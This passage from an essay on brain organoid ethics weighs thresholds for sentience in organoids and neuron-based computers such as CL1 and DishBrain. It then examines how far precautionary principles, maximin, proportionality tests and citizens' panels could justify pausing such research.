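The argument for the rule starts with human brain death. On all five positions, a person whose brainstem has permanently stopped working is no longer sentient, which is why doctors may take organs from brain-dead donors. Supporters of midbrain theories think the upper part of the brainstem can itself produce feeling, while those who favour the cortex think the cortex produces feeling and needs the brainstem only to keep it running. An organoid with no brainstem therefore lacks something that human sentience requires on every position. One with a working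 brainstem would probably be sentient on at least one position, which is enough to make it a candidate.

Birch offers the rule as one sufficient condition for candidature and accepts that there may be others. If the brainstem only switches the cortex on, as the power-cable comparison suggests, something else might do the same. A supporter of R2 or R3 could then worry about an elaborate cortical organoid kept active by outside stimulation. Birch's clause about artificial substitutes would cover equipment that regulated arousal, but perhaps not cruder stimulation.

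The parts for such an organoid are becoming available. Kathuria's laboratory, which made the blueberry-sized assembloid, already grows brainstem organoids alongside cortical and spinal cord ones, according to Undark. To satisfy the rule, the brainstem tissue would also have to regulate arousal and produce sleep-wake cycles. In 2024 Birch knew of no organoid outside an animal that had such cycles.

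### Assuming consciousness and asking what kind

Niikawa and colleagues think no one can yet tell whether an organoid is conscious, so they propose to assume that it is. Their principle applies when theories disagree about whether something is conscious and treating it as unconscious would do it more harm than good. Researchers can then ask what kinds of experience an organoid could have by looking at its physiological states, the stimuli it responds to, the structure of its networks and the functions it performs. For example, an organoid that responds to light might have primitive visual experiences, and one built like the limbic system, which is involved in emotion, might have primitive emotions.

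The paper illustrates the logic with a box of ice cream. If you know the box contains ice cream, a smell of vanilla is good evidence that the flavour is vanilla. If you don't know what is in the box, the smell could come from a cake or a perfume. Similarly, a response to light suggests visual experience only if we already assume that the organoid is conscious. The danger is that people forget this assumption. A laboratory might end up with a detailed list of an organoid's likely experiences and still have no evidence that it experiences anything.

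The principle is also very easy to trigger. Treating an organoid as conscious can hardly hurt the organoid, so in practice a disagreement between theories is enough, and Niikawa and colleagues count every theory that academics seriously discuss, panpsychism included. They offer three reasons why this needn't lead to protecting amoebas or particles:

- The principle is meant for existing ethical worries, and nobody is seriously worried about amoebas.
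- Consciousness alone doesn't earn protection. Their restrictions apply only to organoids that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences.
- People may cancel the assumption if it would cost humans a great deal and most theories imply that the thing isn't conscious.

Relying on existing worries is risky, since people have often failed to worry about animals that clearly suffered. Cancellation is more useful, but it depends on counting theories, and a theory doesn't become more probable because philosophers have produced many variants of it. The distinction between consciousness and valence is the most valuable part, because it means a proposal to stop biological computing needs evidence about unpleasant experience in particular. Niikawa and colleagues think current organoids are unlikely to feel bodily pain or pleasure, but they leave open that the tissue might have a more primitive kind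 of valenced experience.

### Three cases

The table applies each threshold to a flat culture such as the one in a CL1, an organoid that models only the cortex, and an assembloid with a working brainstem. All the thresholds except the nonzero standard were written for organoids, so the results for the flat culture extend those thresholds beyond their original use.

| Threshold | Flat culture (CL1) | Cortical organoid | Assembloid with a working brainstem |
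|---|---|---|---|
| Any nonzero chance | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Resembles a 20-week fetal brain | Does not meet it | Not at present | Only if the rest of its structure is advanced enough |
| Sufficient for consciousness on any serious and credible theory | Does not meet it | Not at present; a thalamus or subplate would be a warning sign | Meets it |
| Brainstem rule | Does not meet it | Does not meet it, though other evidence could make it a candidate | Meets it at any size |
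| Assume consciousness, then ask what kind | Conscious by assumption; little sign of valence | Conscious by assumption; bodily pain unlikely | Conscious by assumption; valence plausible |

A CL1 culture has no midbrain, no thalamus and no brain-like architecture. Birch says that samples of neural tissue are not sentience candidates, and points out that neuroscientists have worked with small pieces of cortex for years without anyone suggesting that the tissue might feel something. Unlike most tissue samples, however, a CL1 culture acts on a simulated world and receives feedback. This difference might matter on the enactive theory, which holds that consciousness requires a body that interacts skilfully with its surroundings. Niikawa and colleagues class the theory as conservative because it excludes organoids in a dish, but they find it unclear what it implies about an organoid with a body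 that it could move. There is similar uncertainty about a culture that steers a simulated agent, but a paddle on a screen is barely a body, and the argument is too weak to make the culture a sentience candidate.

Cortical organoids are harder to dismiss. In 2019 Trujillo and colleagues grew some for ten months and recorded bursts of synchronised activity that became stronger and more frequent. A statistical model trained only on the brain recordings of premature infants could estimate the ages of organoids older than 25 weeks better than chance. Birch calls the result a "wake-up call", but warns that it doesn't make the organoids equivalent to infant brains. The estimates depend on whichever features the two kinds of recording share, and a moderate correlation leaves room for large differences. These organoids also had no blood vessels.

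The thresholds differ most in how they classify the assembloid. A tiny one with a working brainstem could fall well short of a 20-week fetal brain, so Koplin and Savulescu would leave it under ordinary stem cell rules, but it would be a candidate under the brainstem rule. The brainstem rule is the better guide here because it tests for a mechanism that is sufficient for feeling under some reasonable theories, while overall likeness to a fetus is only a rough sign that such mechanisms are present.

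It is fairly clear that only the nonzero standard and the assumption of consciousness apply to the CL1 cultures in the data centres now running in Melbourne and Singapore. Niikawa and colleagues would restrict the use of these cultures only if they could have valenced experiences. Someone who wants to stop these machines today needs a further argument, such as the Novel Minds Project's warning about future systems.

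### Metzinger's four conditions applied to DishBrain

Metzinger's conditions are more specific, because they concern suffering itself. A system that suffers must:

1. be capable of conscious experience;
2. have a "phenomenal self-model", an image of itself that lets it experience a state as its own;
3. have preferences that events can frustrate, which puts it into a state with negative valence;
4. experience that state as "transparent", meaning simply real, so that it can't step back from it.

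Milford and colleagues applied these to DishBrain. Its makers had built it around Friston's free energy principle, so Milford and colleagues used a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Mark Solms developed from that principle with Friston. According to this theory, an organism feels growing uncertainty as unpleasant and a return to balance as pleasant.

On that basis, they argue that a sufficiently complex DishBrain could be conscious, but they question whether the actual one is, because it has so few neurons compared with a human brain. They leave open whether it has a self-model. Metzinger connects self-models with the ability to adapt to a changing environment, and DishBrain adapts, so they think it "not entirely unreasonable" to consider that it has a rudimentary one. The theory implies negative valence, because missing the ball is a failed prediction. They see no reason to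 doubt that any experience would be transparent, since the ability to distance oneself from an experience takes extra computation and seems to have evolved rarely.

They conclude that the experiment offers no clear evidence of artificial suffering, but that suffering is compatible with the makers' own commitments. They think a moratorium on all related research may go too far. But until there is some agreement on what consciousness is and how to measure it, they want research like DishBrain "strictly curtailed", with limits on the number and type of neurons, the uses and the duration.

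The argument has several weak points. Plenty of software adapts to a changing environment, and no one suspects it of having a self-model. In Solms's theory, pleasure and displeasure track how far an organism has drifted from the balance it needs to survive. DishBrain had no body to keep in balance, so Milford and colleagues instead treat the electrode feedback as an internal state, although it came from outside the tissue. Birch also counts Solms among those who think the midbrain is central to sentience. DishBrain's neurons were cortical, so on this reading the theory counts against feeling in the dish.

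Metzinger's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for suffering, so they are most useful for ruling it out. Saying that a device is compatible with them means only that nobody has excluded suffering, which brings back the nonzero standard.

### Looking for signs in tissue

Scientists mostly rely on behaviour to judge whether animals are sentient. Birch and Browning note that if an injured animal learns to give itself a painkiller, that is some evidence that the injury feels bad. A typical organoid can't do this because it has few or no connections to senses or muscles. If it were sentient, it would be what Bayne, Seth and Massimini call an "island of awareness", with no way of showing it. Even an organoid with muscles attached might fail a behavioural test because it couldn't coordinate them.

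A CL1 has inputs and outputs, but engineers decide what they mean. The decoder turns activity in one region of the chip into a move to the left, but it could turn the same activity into a dose of painkiller. The neurons' activity can still be informative, but it is much harder to interpret than the behavior of an animal nursing a wound.

Reactions to harmful stimuli can also mislead. Sergiu Pașca's team at Stanford joined four organoids to model the pathway that carries pain signals to the brain. The tissue reacted when the team applied capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn. But Alta Charo, a professor emerita of law and bioethics, explains in KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026) that this network lacks the circuitry to feel pain. A lack of pain receptors doesn't rule out suffering either. People with phantom pain suffer without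 any stimulus from the missing limb, and Birch thinks an organoid could develop the brain's pain pathways and have them fire unpredictably. Koplin and Savulescu add that an organoid might suffer from sensory deprivation.

Researchers therefore want tests that don't depend on behaviour. To calculate one such measure, the perturbational complexity index, doctors stimulate a patient's cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the response is. The score distinguishes people who are awake from those who are asleep or under anaesthesia. Milford and colleagues doubt that it would work on DishBrain. The network is probably too small to score highly, and since even infants score differently from adults, nobody would know how to interpret the result. Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) say in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* that new tests are urgently needed and that most existing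 ones are of limited use.

The most detailed recent proposal is from the neuroscientists Lucia Melloni and Stanislas Dehaene, who published a framework for testing organoids in the journal *Neuron* on 11 November 2026. According to Weiler's *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* (2026), Melloni doesn't think current organoids are conscious, but she finds it conceivable that future ones could be and wants the tests ready. Russia's Channel 5 describes the idea with the example of a listener who hears the syllables "ba-ba-ba-ba-bu" over and over. The brain can register the change from "ba" to "bu" without conscious attention. After enough repetitions, the listener comes to expect the "bu", so "ba-ba-ba-ba-ba" is a surprise, even though all its syllables are the same. In humans, noticing that kind of broken pattern may involve conscious perception.

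For organoids, Melloni and Dehaene would replace the syllables with electrical pulses. Their framework has eight tests of increasing difficulty, in which researchers repeat a sequence, alter it and record whether the tissue reacts. A response to the absence of an expected pulse would be particularly informative, because no new stimulus triggers it. If an organoid showed the characteristic responses in several tests, scientists would have grounds to investigate further. Similar tests should be feasible on the flat cultures in a CL1.

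Passing the pulse tests would not prove consciousness, since a few lines of software can detect a missing pulse. Hakwan Lau and colleagues, also writing in *Neuron*, raise a more general doubt, which The Brighter Side summarises in *As AI systems evolve could they really become conscious?*. Many experiments compare brain activity when people see an image with activity when something, such as a second image shown immediately afterwards, keeps it out of awareness. But the second image also makes the first harder to process, so the signals that scientists associate with consciousness may reflect ordinary information processing. A test based on those signals would have the same flaw. The pulse tests also don't measure valence, so an organoid could pass all eight without minding anything that happened to it.

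UC Santa Cruz (2025) announced a $1.9 million project to develop benchmarks for learning in organoids, partly to monitor them for emerging consciousness. Learning is a poor proxy for consciousness, as DishBrain showed. Combining several measures should help, and China's 2025 national guidelines already require researchers to check for consciousness with more than one method, according to *Brain organoids and brain disease organoids model* (2026). But agreement between them is weak evidence if all the methods rest on the same mistaken theory.

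### Finding the boundary may mean crossing it

To know whether a test for consciousness works, scientists would ideally try it on some organoids that are conscious and others that aren't. McKeown (2023) describes a dilemma in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*. Finding out what makes an organoid conscious could require creating conscious ones, which might suffer. But if nobody does that research, scientists could go on causing suffering by accident because they don't know which organoids are conscious. McKeown compares these scientists to blindfolded children trying to pin the tail on a donkey.

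One option would be to create a few conscious organoids on purpose, learn what makes them conscious, and keep all later ones below that threshold. This might reduce total suffering, but McKeown doesn't think it would work. Treatments for brain disorders will require increasingly lifelike assembloids, and research on conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder may require tissue that can experience stress. McKeown would therefore continue medical research and accept the risk, because the potential benefit to patients is greater. He admits that this puts human welfare first and that critics could call it speciesist.

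The dilemma is a problem for any moratorium meant to last until scientists understand consciousness, because a strict moratorium could forbid the research needed to end it. But the dilemma is less severe than McKeown suggests. Scientists can validate tests for consciousness on people who are awake, asleep or under anaesthesia before using them on organoids. They can also start with simple tissue, repeat the tests as it becomes more complex, and stop at a warning sign such as a sleep-wake cycle. Neither method would give certainty, since a test that works on people might fail on tissue.

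McKeown's reason for going further is also specific to medicine. A model of post-traumatic stress may be more useful if it can feel stress, but a computer that detects fraud or steers a robot doesn't have to feel anything. A company could leave midbrain tissue out of its machines and still sell them.

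## Applying a precautionary principle without banning everything

A credible risk of suffering doesn't determine what anyone should do about it. People who want to act before the science is settled usually appeal to a precautionary principle, one of a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm. A moratorium proposal needs a more exact rule than "err on the side of caution". In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Birch called that phrase a very vague slogan, which people can use for anything from the tiniest gesture to dramatic changes in how everyone lives.

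### From Rio to octopuses to organoids

The principle comes from environmental policy. Regulators had often ignored early warnings because nobody had proved a causal link, for example between asbestos and lung disease, and the proof came too late to prevent severe damage. At a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts this with a more demanding text that about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They wanted precautions even where cause and effect remain partly unproven, the burden of proof placed on the people behind an activity, and an open, democratic process that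 considers every alternative, including doing nothing.

Similar reasoning soon appeared in animal law. In 1992, the year of the Rio Declaration, the British government asked an advisory committee whether the law on animal experiments should cover octopuses and their relatives. The committee found too little evidence to say "with any certainty" that they could suffer, but gave the benefit of the doubt to one species, *Octopus vulgaris*. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) sees this decision as an early form of precautionary thinking, though an odd one, since there are about 300 species of octopus. In 2010 the European Union protected all octopuses, squid and cuttlefish used in research. Its expert panel had also recommended protecting crabs and lobsters, but the EU left them out after bioscience representatives argued that including them would burden researchers.

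Birch argues that nobody will ever be absolutely certain that an animal species is sentient, so a lack of certainty is a bad reason to deny it basic protection. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* extends this reasoning to organoids. It says that if there is real doubt about whether an organoid could be sentient, scientists shouldn't wait for definitive evidence before treating it as if it were.

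But people knew who might be harmed by asbestos and had to find out whether the dust harmed them, whereas nobody knows whether there is anyone to harm in an organoid. Conclusive evidence on asbestos also eventually arrived, but it may never arrive for sentience, so a stopgap measure could last indefinitely.

Birch therefore bases his case on a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering rather than on the environmental record, so someone could reject precaution about pesticides and still accept his argument. He thinks all the major religions and every reasonable ethical theory support this duty. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if people failed to take proportionate steps to prevent it. Someone who ignores a realistic possibility of suffering is negligent or reckless, and any suffering that results is gratuitous.

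### A rule for choosing, for weighing evidence, or for procedure

Philosophers have used the precautionary principle for three different purposes. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks a good account should cover all three.

The precautionary principle can serve as a *decision rule* for choosing a policy. A government might use it to conclude that laboratories should stop making a certain kind of assembloid.

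As a *rule about evidence*, the precautionary principle concerns how much proof people should demand before they accept a claim. A regulator might want strong evidence before accepting that a tissue cannot suffer, but only modest evidence before treating it as though it might. However, scientists who gave extra weight to every alarming result would form a biased picture of organoids. Some philosophers answer that research and regulation have different aims, so a laboratory can report exactly what it found and leave the regulator to decide how much doubt to tolerate.

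As a *constraint on procedure*, the principle governs how people reach a decision. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes the version Steel favours, which requires decision-makers to avoid rules that let scientific uncertainty paralyse them. The Wingspread rule on the burden of proof is also procedural. Cortical Labs could not prove that its cultures are incapable of suffering, because no accepted test exists. A law that demanded such proof would therefore amount to a ban without anyone having to argue for one.

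### Weak and strong versions

Most versions of the decision rule combine a harm, a standard of knowledge and a precaution. Let *A* be an activity, *H* a serious harm and *P* a precaution against *H*.

- Weak version: if *A* might cause *H*, uncertainty about whether it does is not a sufficient reason to reject *P*.
- Strong version: if there is a scientifically plausible way for *A* to cause *H*, people ought to adopt *P*.

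The Rio text is weak in this sense, and the Wingspread text is closer to the strong version. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a formulation in which *H* is a catastrophe and *P* means that the activity should be "phased out or significantly restricted".

The weak version of the precautionary principle only removes uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, so a person can accept it and still oppose every moratorium on biological computing. What the strong version forbids depends almost entirely on how "plausible" is defined. If every theory of consciousness counts as plausible, the rule forbids even kidney organoids, whereas Birch's range of realistic positions would limit it to cases such as an organoid with a working brainstem.

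### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Some philosophers have tried to make the strong version precise with a rule called *maximin*, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If *u*(*a*, *s*) is the value of option *a* in state *s*, maximin selects the option with the highest minimum of *u*(*a*, *s*) across all states. The rule requires only a ranking of outcomes, not their probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody knows how likely suffering is.

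Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. Suppose one option yields 7 in a good state of the world and 6 in a bad one, while another yields 15 or 5. Under maximin, the first option is better because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. But if the good state had a probability of 99 per cent, the first option would be worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9.

A rival rule, *minimax regret*, is to choose the option that minimises the largest amount by which the outcome could fall short of the best available result. It can conflict with maximin, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson showed with the example of a dying lake. Adding a chemical might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, and in every case it would do some harm to animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst result of adding the chemical is −17 and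 the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. But doing nothing could fall 7 short of the best result, while adding the chemical could fall only 5 short, so minimax regret favours adding it. Supporters of minimax regret like that it gives weight to forgone benefits, which for organoids would include treatments that a halt prevented.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue maximin by limiting when people may use it. He drew on John Rawls, who had defended a similar rule in his theory of justice. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's wording, four conditions have to hold:

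1. Knowledge of how likely the outcomes are is impossible or extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The table shows how these apply to a data centre of flat cultures and to organoids with a working brainstem, which someone might grow for computing or medical research.

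| Condition | CL1 data centre | Brainstem organoid for computing | Brainstem organoid for medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihoods unknown | Largely met, though most researchers think the chance very low | Met | Met |
| Little interest in further gains | Arguable: ordinary chips can do much of the work, but drug discovery is among the aims | Met, if tissue without a brainstem computes as well | Not met for patients who lack a good treatment |
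| Rejected options have unacceptable outcomes | Only if later systems suffer on a large scale | Possibly, at commercial scale | Doubtful for a few organoids, since society accepts comparable harm to mice |
| Outcomes realistic | Not met | Met | Met |

Maximin therefore gives no reason to close the data centres in Melbourne and Singapore today, because nobody has shown that suffering in their cell cultures is a realistic possibility. It comes closest to justifying a halt to the use of brainstem organoids in commercial computing. The case for stopping medical research on the same tissue is much weaker, because the possible gains matter a great deal to patients.

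Steel thinks Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. When a precaution has almost no downside and prevents a catastrophe, it is justified under nearly every sensible rule, so the example doesn't show which rule to follow when the trade-offs are hard. The cases in the table support this. A company that can leave out the brainstem and still sell computers has reason to do so without maximin, and maximin doesn't apply to the difficult medical case. Steel also states the conditions more strictly than the Encyclopedia does, requiring the precaution to guarantee that the catastrophe won't happen, which a pause in one country could not do.

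*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's rule doesn't match people's intuitions even about the standard environmental cases. It proposes that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match those intuitions better, and that precaution can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong. If so, "weak" and "strong" are convenient labels for two texts but don't measure how precautionary each one is.

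Precaution may also not require the likelihoods to be unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes a dislike of not knowing the odds from the view that bad scenarios deserve extra attention even when the odds are known, and argues that the second is a better basis for precaution. On that view, the case for caution would remain even if scientists one day reliably estimated the chance that an organoid suffers.

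### When the precaution is also a risk

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pressed the best-known objection to the principle, which is that its weak version is trivial and its strong version contradicts itself. The weak version is trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. The strong version can forbid both an activity and the precaution against it, because precautions can cause serious harm too, and then it gives no guidance.

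The charge that the weak precautionary principle is trivial is the less convincing half of the objection, because experts have repeatedly acted as if the principle were false. Surgeons performed major operations on infants without anaesthesia until the 1980s. Birch told 80,000 Hours that in 1994 a task force declared with great confidence that patients in a vegetative state could not feel pain, when a science of consciousness barely existed. One patient with that diagnosis, Kate Bainbridge, later recovered and described how painful and frightening her treatment had been.

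The strong version of the precautionary principle poses a serious problem for anyone who wants to halt organoid research, because a halt also has a plausible route to serious harm. Scientists used brain organoids to show how the Zika virus damages the developing brain, an effect that had not appeared in mice, and within two years they had found a drug that could protect the babies of infected mothers. A halt could plausibly delay such discoveries. It could also keep laboratories using animals, as the Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group, a network of scientists, philosophers and lawyers, warns in its consensus paper, *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2026). The group points out that research animals would probably suffer far more than the organoids that could replace them.

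This objection applies much less to commercial computing, because shutting down the Singapore rack would not shift work such as credit card fraud detection to mice. It matters there mainly for customers who use the machines to test drugs or study disease.

Steel finds several defenses of the precautionary principle inadequate. One is to set a minimum standard of evidence, but the harm from a halt may also meet that standard. Another is to consider only the danger that prompted the discussion, as when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection and ignores the risk of resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for ignoring significant side effects. A third is that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to do good. But imposing a regulation is an action, so the government causes any harm that results.

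Steel's own answer is proportionality, which he thinks others have left too vague. Birch explains that it requires, in part, that a precaution not create a new threat serious enough to justify undoing it. A ban on all neural organoids would fail this test, because the threat to patients is at least as credible as the threat to the tissue. A pause on one rare kind of organoid could pass, since scientists could continue most of their work with other kinds. This keeps the principle from contradicting itself, but only for narrow measures, so campaigners for a general halt can't use it.

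### A clash with other rules of choice

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson raised a more technical objection to the principle as a decision rule. He considered a comparative version, in which we should prefer the less risky of two acts if both could lead to equally terrible outcomes. Peterson proved that this rule cannot be combined with all of a set of conditions that many decision theorists accept, including that a person should be able to rank the options without going round in circles, and that a better chance of a good result can make up for some small enough rise in the chance of disaster.

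The comparative rule and the condition about trade-offs can conflict. Suppose stopping a line of research would lower the chance of creating a suffering organoid by one in a billion, but would deprive patients of a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The comparative rule would require stopping, however small the difference in risk, while the condition about trade-offs implies that some differences are small enough to accept.

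*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* reports a common view that the principle applies only when people can't assign probabilities or build an accurate predictive model. Even then, people can often make the comparisons of likelihood that Peterson's rule requires. An organoid with a working brainstem is more likely to suffer than one without, even though nobody can say how likely either is.

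A defender of the precautionary principle could also reject the condition about trade-offs, because some outcomes may be so bad that no gain makes up for them. That is hard to maintain about a single organoid in a society that experiments on mice, though it may be easier to maintain about suffering on a vast scale. The better reply is to stop using the principle to rank acts. Peterson's proof is about principles that rank acts, so it doesn't apply to a requirement to discuss precautions or a rule about how much evidence to demand. Peterson himself has defended a version of the principle about what decision-makers should believe.

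### Consistency with the treatment of mice

Scientists already do harmful research on mice, which are certainly sentient, and on bees, which may be. Ishida and colleagues also argue that it would be inconsistent to accept this research yet hold that sentience by itself justifies prohibiting organoid research.

This is a good argument against a ban that rests only on the possibility of sentience, but it doesn't show that organoid research should go on as it is. It has no force against people who, like Ohayon and Lam, also reject animal experiments, and people who accept them usually attach conditions. In Britain, scientists need a licence for any procedure that would cause an animal at least as much pain as an injection, and they have to convince an ethical review board that the benefits justify the harm. If a potentially sentient organoid deserves the same treatment as a mouse, its users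 should have to make a similar case. A medical researcher might succeed, but it is hard to imagine a board letting a company keep mice in distress to process data.

The result also depends on whether organoids are compared with mice or with embryos. Birch points out that many people accept limits on research with older human embryos, even though scientists could learn a great deal from it, because other valuable research remains possible. Consistency with the rules for mice points towards licences, while consistency with the rules for embryos could support a ban on particular kinds of organoid. Organoids are human, like embryos, but might have feelings like those of mice, so people who want consistency first have to decide which similarity matters.

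### Testing a pause on one kind of organoid

Under Birch's four PARC tests, a proportionate precaution must be permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent. Suppose a government is considering a five-year pause on growing organoids with a working brainstem, which are sentience candidates under Birch's brainstem rule. It could instead ban all neural organoid research, license the brainstem organoids as it licenses animal experiments, or do nothing.

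The test of permissibility in principle rules out options that would violate absolute human rights, such as freedom from slavery or from medical experiments without consent, or that depart too far from society's values. It rules out very few, because governments may lawfully restrict many other rights for good reason. All four options would probably pass. Patients might object that a ban on research threatens their right to life, but Birch denies that forgoing medical breakthroughs violates anyone's right to life.

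An adequate measure reduces the risk to an acceptable level or, where that is impossible, by as much as any permissible option can. Birch wants scientists to estimate the reduction, state how confident they are and describe probabilities with terms from a fixed scale. One scale used by British officials reserves "realistic possibility" for probabilities of around 40 per cent or more. Birch considers that threshold unwarranted. Under it, hardly any organoid would qualify as a sentience candidate. The pause does well on adequacy if laboratories comply, although it would leave open other routes to sentience, such as a cortical organoid kept active by outside stimulation. Doing nothing would be hard to defend once such organoids existed.

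A precaution is reasonably necessary if it is no more burdensome than an adequate result requires. Birch's example is the European Union's 2018 ban on three pesticides credibly linked to the collapse of bee colonies, which did not extend to every synthetic pesticide. A ban on all neural organoids fails this test, because most of them pose no comparable risk. The choice between the pause and the licence is harder. If a review board could keep the risk acceptably low, the pause would be more restrictive than necessary. But a board can weigh harms only if it has some idea what they are. It knows the signs of pain in a mouse and can insist on anaesthetics. If nobody knows how to recognise or relieve distress in an organoid, the board has little basis for weighing the harms, and a pause looks more necessary.

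The consistency test covers past decisions, other current measures and any new risks that the precaution creates. Birch's example is school closure during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments closed schools to slow infection, and critics replied that precaution required keeping them open because closure put children at grave risk. Pausing work on organoids creates the risk that scientists will turn to animals instead. Officials could ask the affected laboratories how many would do so. Officials would also have to explain why they had paused work on organoids while experiments on mice continued. Birch allows a break with precedent for a good reason, such as new evidence.

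On balance, the pause could pass all four tests, at least until scientists know how to detect and prevent distress in such tissue. Birch lists a moratorium, an indefinite ban and a licensing scheme as options for debate, without choosing among them. The tests are a good way to organise a disagreement, but two careful people could apply them and reach different results, because their values affect how they interpret "acceptable" and "reasonably".

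None of these tests applies until something is a sentience candidate. Birch calls a system that falls short an *investigation priority* if more research could plausibly show that it is a candidate, and if human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions. *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025) recommends asking whether a system is a candidate, an investigation priority or neither. Advanced cortical organoids seem to fit the definition of an investigation priority reasonably well. Flat cultures fit it less well, though a large industry built on them would make research more urgent. In either case the appropriate response is to fund studies, which is a much smaller step than a moratorium.

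### Why Birch wants citizens to decide

Because the tests depend on values, Birch doesn't want experts to apply them alone. He warns of a "tyranny of expert values", in which advisers build their own priorities into what looks like technical advice. When British scientists recommended closing schools in March 2020, they implicitly judged that protecting hospitals and vulnerable people outweighed the harm to children. They may have been right, but the public had been given no chance to weigh the two.

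His alternative is a citizens' panel of at least 150 people, chosen at random to resemble the population. Scientists would decide whether an organoid is a sentience candidate. The panel would then have about six days to consider a published shortlist of options, hear from experts in science, law and ethics, discuss the options in groups of 10 to 25, and vote on each of the four tests. Interested groups could add feasible options to the shortlist beforehand. The panel could also bring in extra members to speak for people who can't attend, such as patients with brain disorders. Elected politicians could still accept or reject the panel's advice.

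Birch considers other ways to settle the matter. Parliaments tend to neglect beings that can't vote, and such questions rarely decide elections. A country can't hold a referendum every time a laboratory publishes a new result. Economists could convert everything into units of well-being, but someone would still have to decide how much an organoid's well-being counts.

The political theorist Cristina Lafont objects that people outside a panel have no reason to defer to it, since they haven't heard the evidence or taken part in the discussion. Birch replies that his panels would have a narrow task and would start from a duty almost everyone accepts. If a panel's recommendation contradicted a government's central promises, such as a moratorium on AI when the government was elected to invest in it, he would favour a referendum as a last resort.

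Members of a panel on organoids might also start with mistaken ideas about the research. Ishida and colleagues review surveys in which a significant number of people connected it with human cloning, and they worry about headlines that call organoids "mini brains". Six days of evidence might correct such ideas. Birch stopped fearing that ordinary people would simply repeat what experts told them after he took part in public dialogues on genome editing in 2021 and 2022, where participants deferred to the scientists on facts but disagreed with them about values. That is encouraging, but organoids are less familiar than farm animals, and nobody on a panel could say from experience what an organoid's life is like, if it is like anything.

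### Making the research proportionate as well

The Asia Pacific group applies proportionality in the opposite direction. Birch's tests ask whether a restriction is justified. Ishida and colleagues take four conditions from the ethicist Göran Hermerén that ask whether the research is:

1. The objective must be important.
2. The means must be relevant to achieving it.
3. The approach must be the most favourable option available.
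4. The means must not be excessive in relation to the goal.

The closer an experiment brings organoids to sentience, the stronger its justification has to be. Researchers would also have to show that no alternative is less troubling.

These conditions separate medicine from computing more sharply than Birch's tests do. A model of a severe brain disease has an important objective, and sometimes no animal or simpler tissue will serve. Steering a robot may also be a worthwhile objective, but silicon can do it, so a computer made with potentially sentient tissue would probably fail the condition about alternatives. The conditions would not apply to current CL1 cultures, because the group wants no such restriction where there are no plausible indicators of sentience.

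The group's core members met in Singapore in November 2024, and the paper appeared in April 2026 with thirty authors. They include Koplin, Savulescu, Browning and Niikawa, who have all proposed ways to protect organoids that might be conscious, and Kagan of Cortical Labs, who has a stake in the outcome. The paper opposes complete prohibition and warns that hype could lead to "premature and unnecessary regulation". It also recommends preparing for sentient organoids before they exist, basing rules on best practice in animal research and aligning national standards. It leaves open whether the rules should be laws or voluntary guidelines. It deliberately says little about organoids connected to computers, so anyone who cites it in defence of biological computing is extending its conclusions.

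In *The precautionary principle and the ethical governance of human brain organoid research*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (August 2026) identify three main problems with applying the principle to organoids. The first is that inferences from similarity have limits, which affects every argument that an organoid may be conscious because it resembles a fetal brain. The second is that scientists want proof before they accept a claim, but the duty to take precautions requires acting before the proof exists. The third is that researchers may move ethically doubtful work to countries with weaker rules, a practice called *ethics dumping*.

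Huang and colleagues still recommend precaution, in the form of rules that become stricter as the risk grows and change with the evidence, proportionate safeguards, and stronger international coordination. Graded rules would help with the conflict over evidence, because a small sign of sentience could trigger closer monitoring and a larger one could trigger a pause. Coordination is harder to achieve, and the five-year pause depends on it. If one government paused work on brainstem organoids and its neighbours did not, the same experiments might continue abroad, and the pause would fail the test of adequacy.

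## Weighing expected suffering against expected benefit

Even a pause that every government observed would delay or prevent some discoveries. Consequentialists judge acts by the value of their outcomes, weighted by probability when the outcomes are uncertain. They would ask whether the suffering a pause might prevent outweighs the loss or delay of those discoveries.

*Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status* (Żuradzki, 2021) sets out the choice in a four-cell table. The table concerns whether laboratory stand-ins for living human brains, including neural organoids, have a higher moral status than the animals that scientists already use.

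| | They have the higher status | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Allow the research** | Under-attribution: significant harm, expected social benefits | No harm, expected social benefits |
| **Ban the research** | No harm, no social benefits | Over-attribution: no harm, no social benefits |

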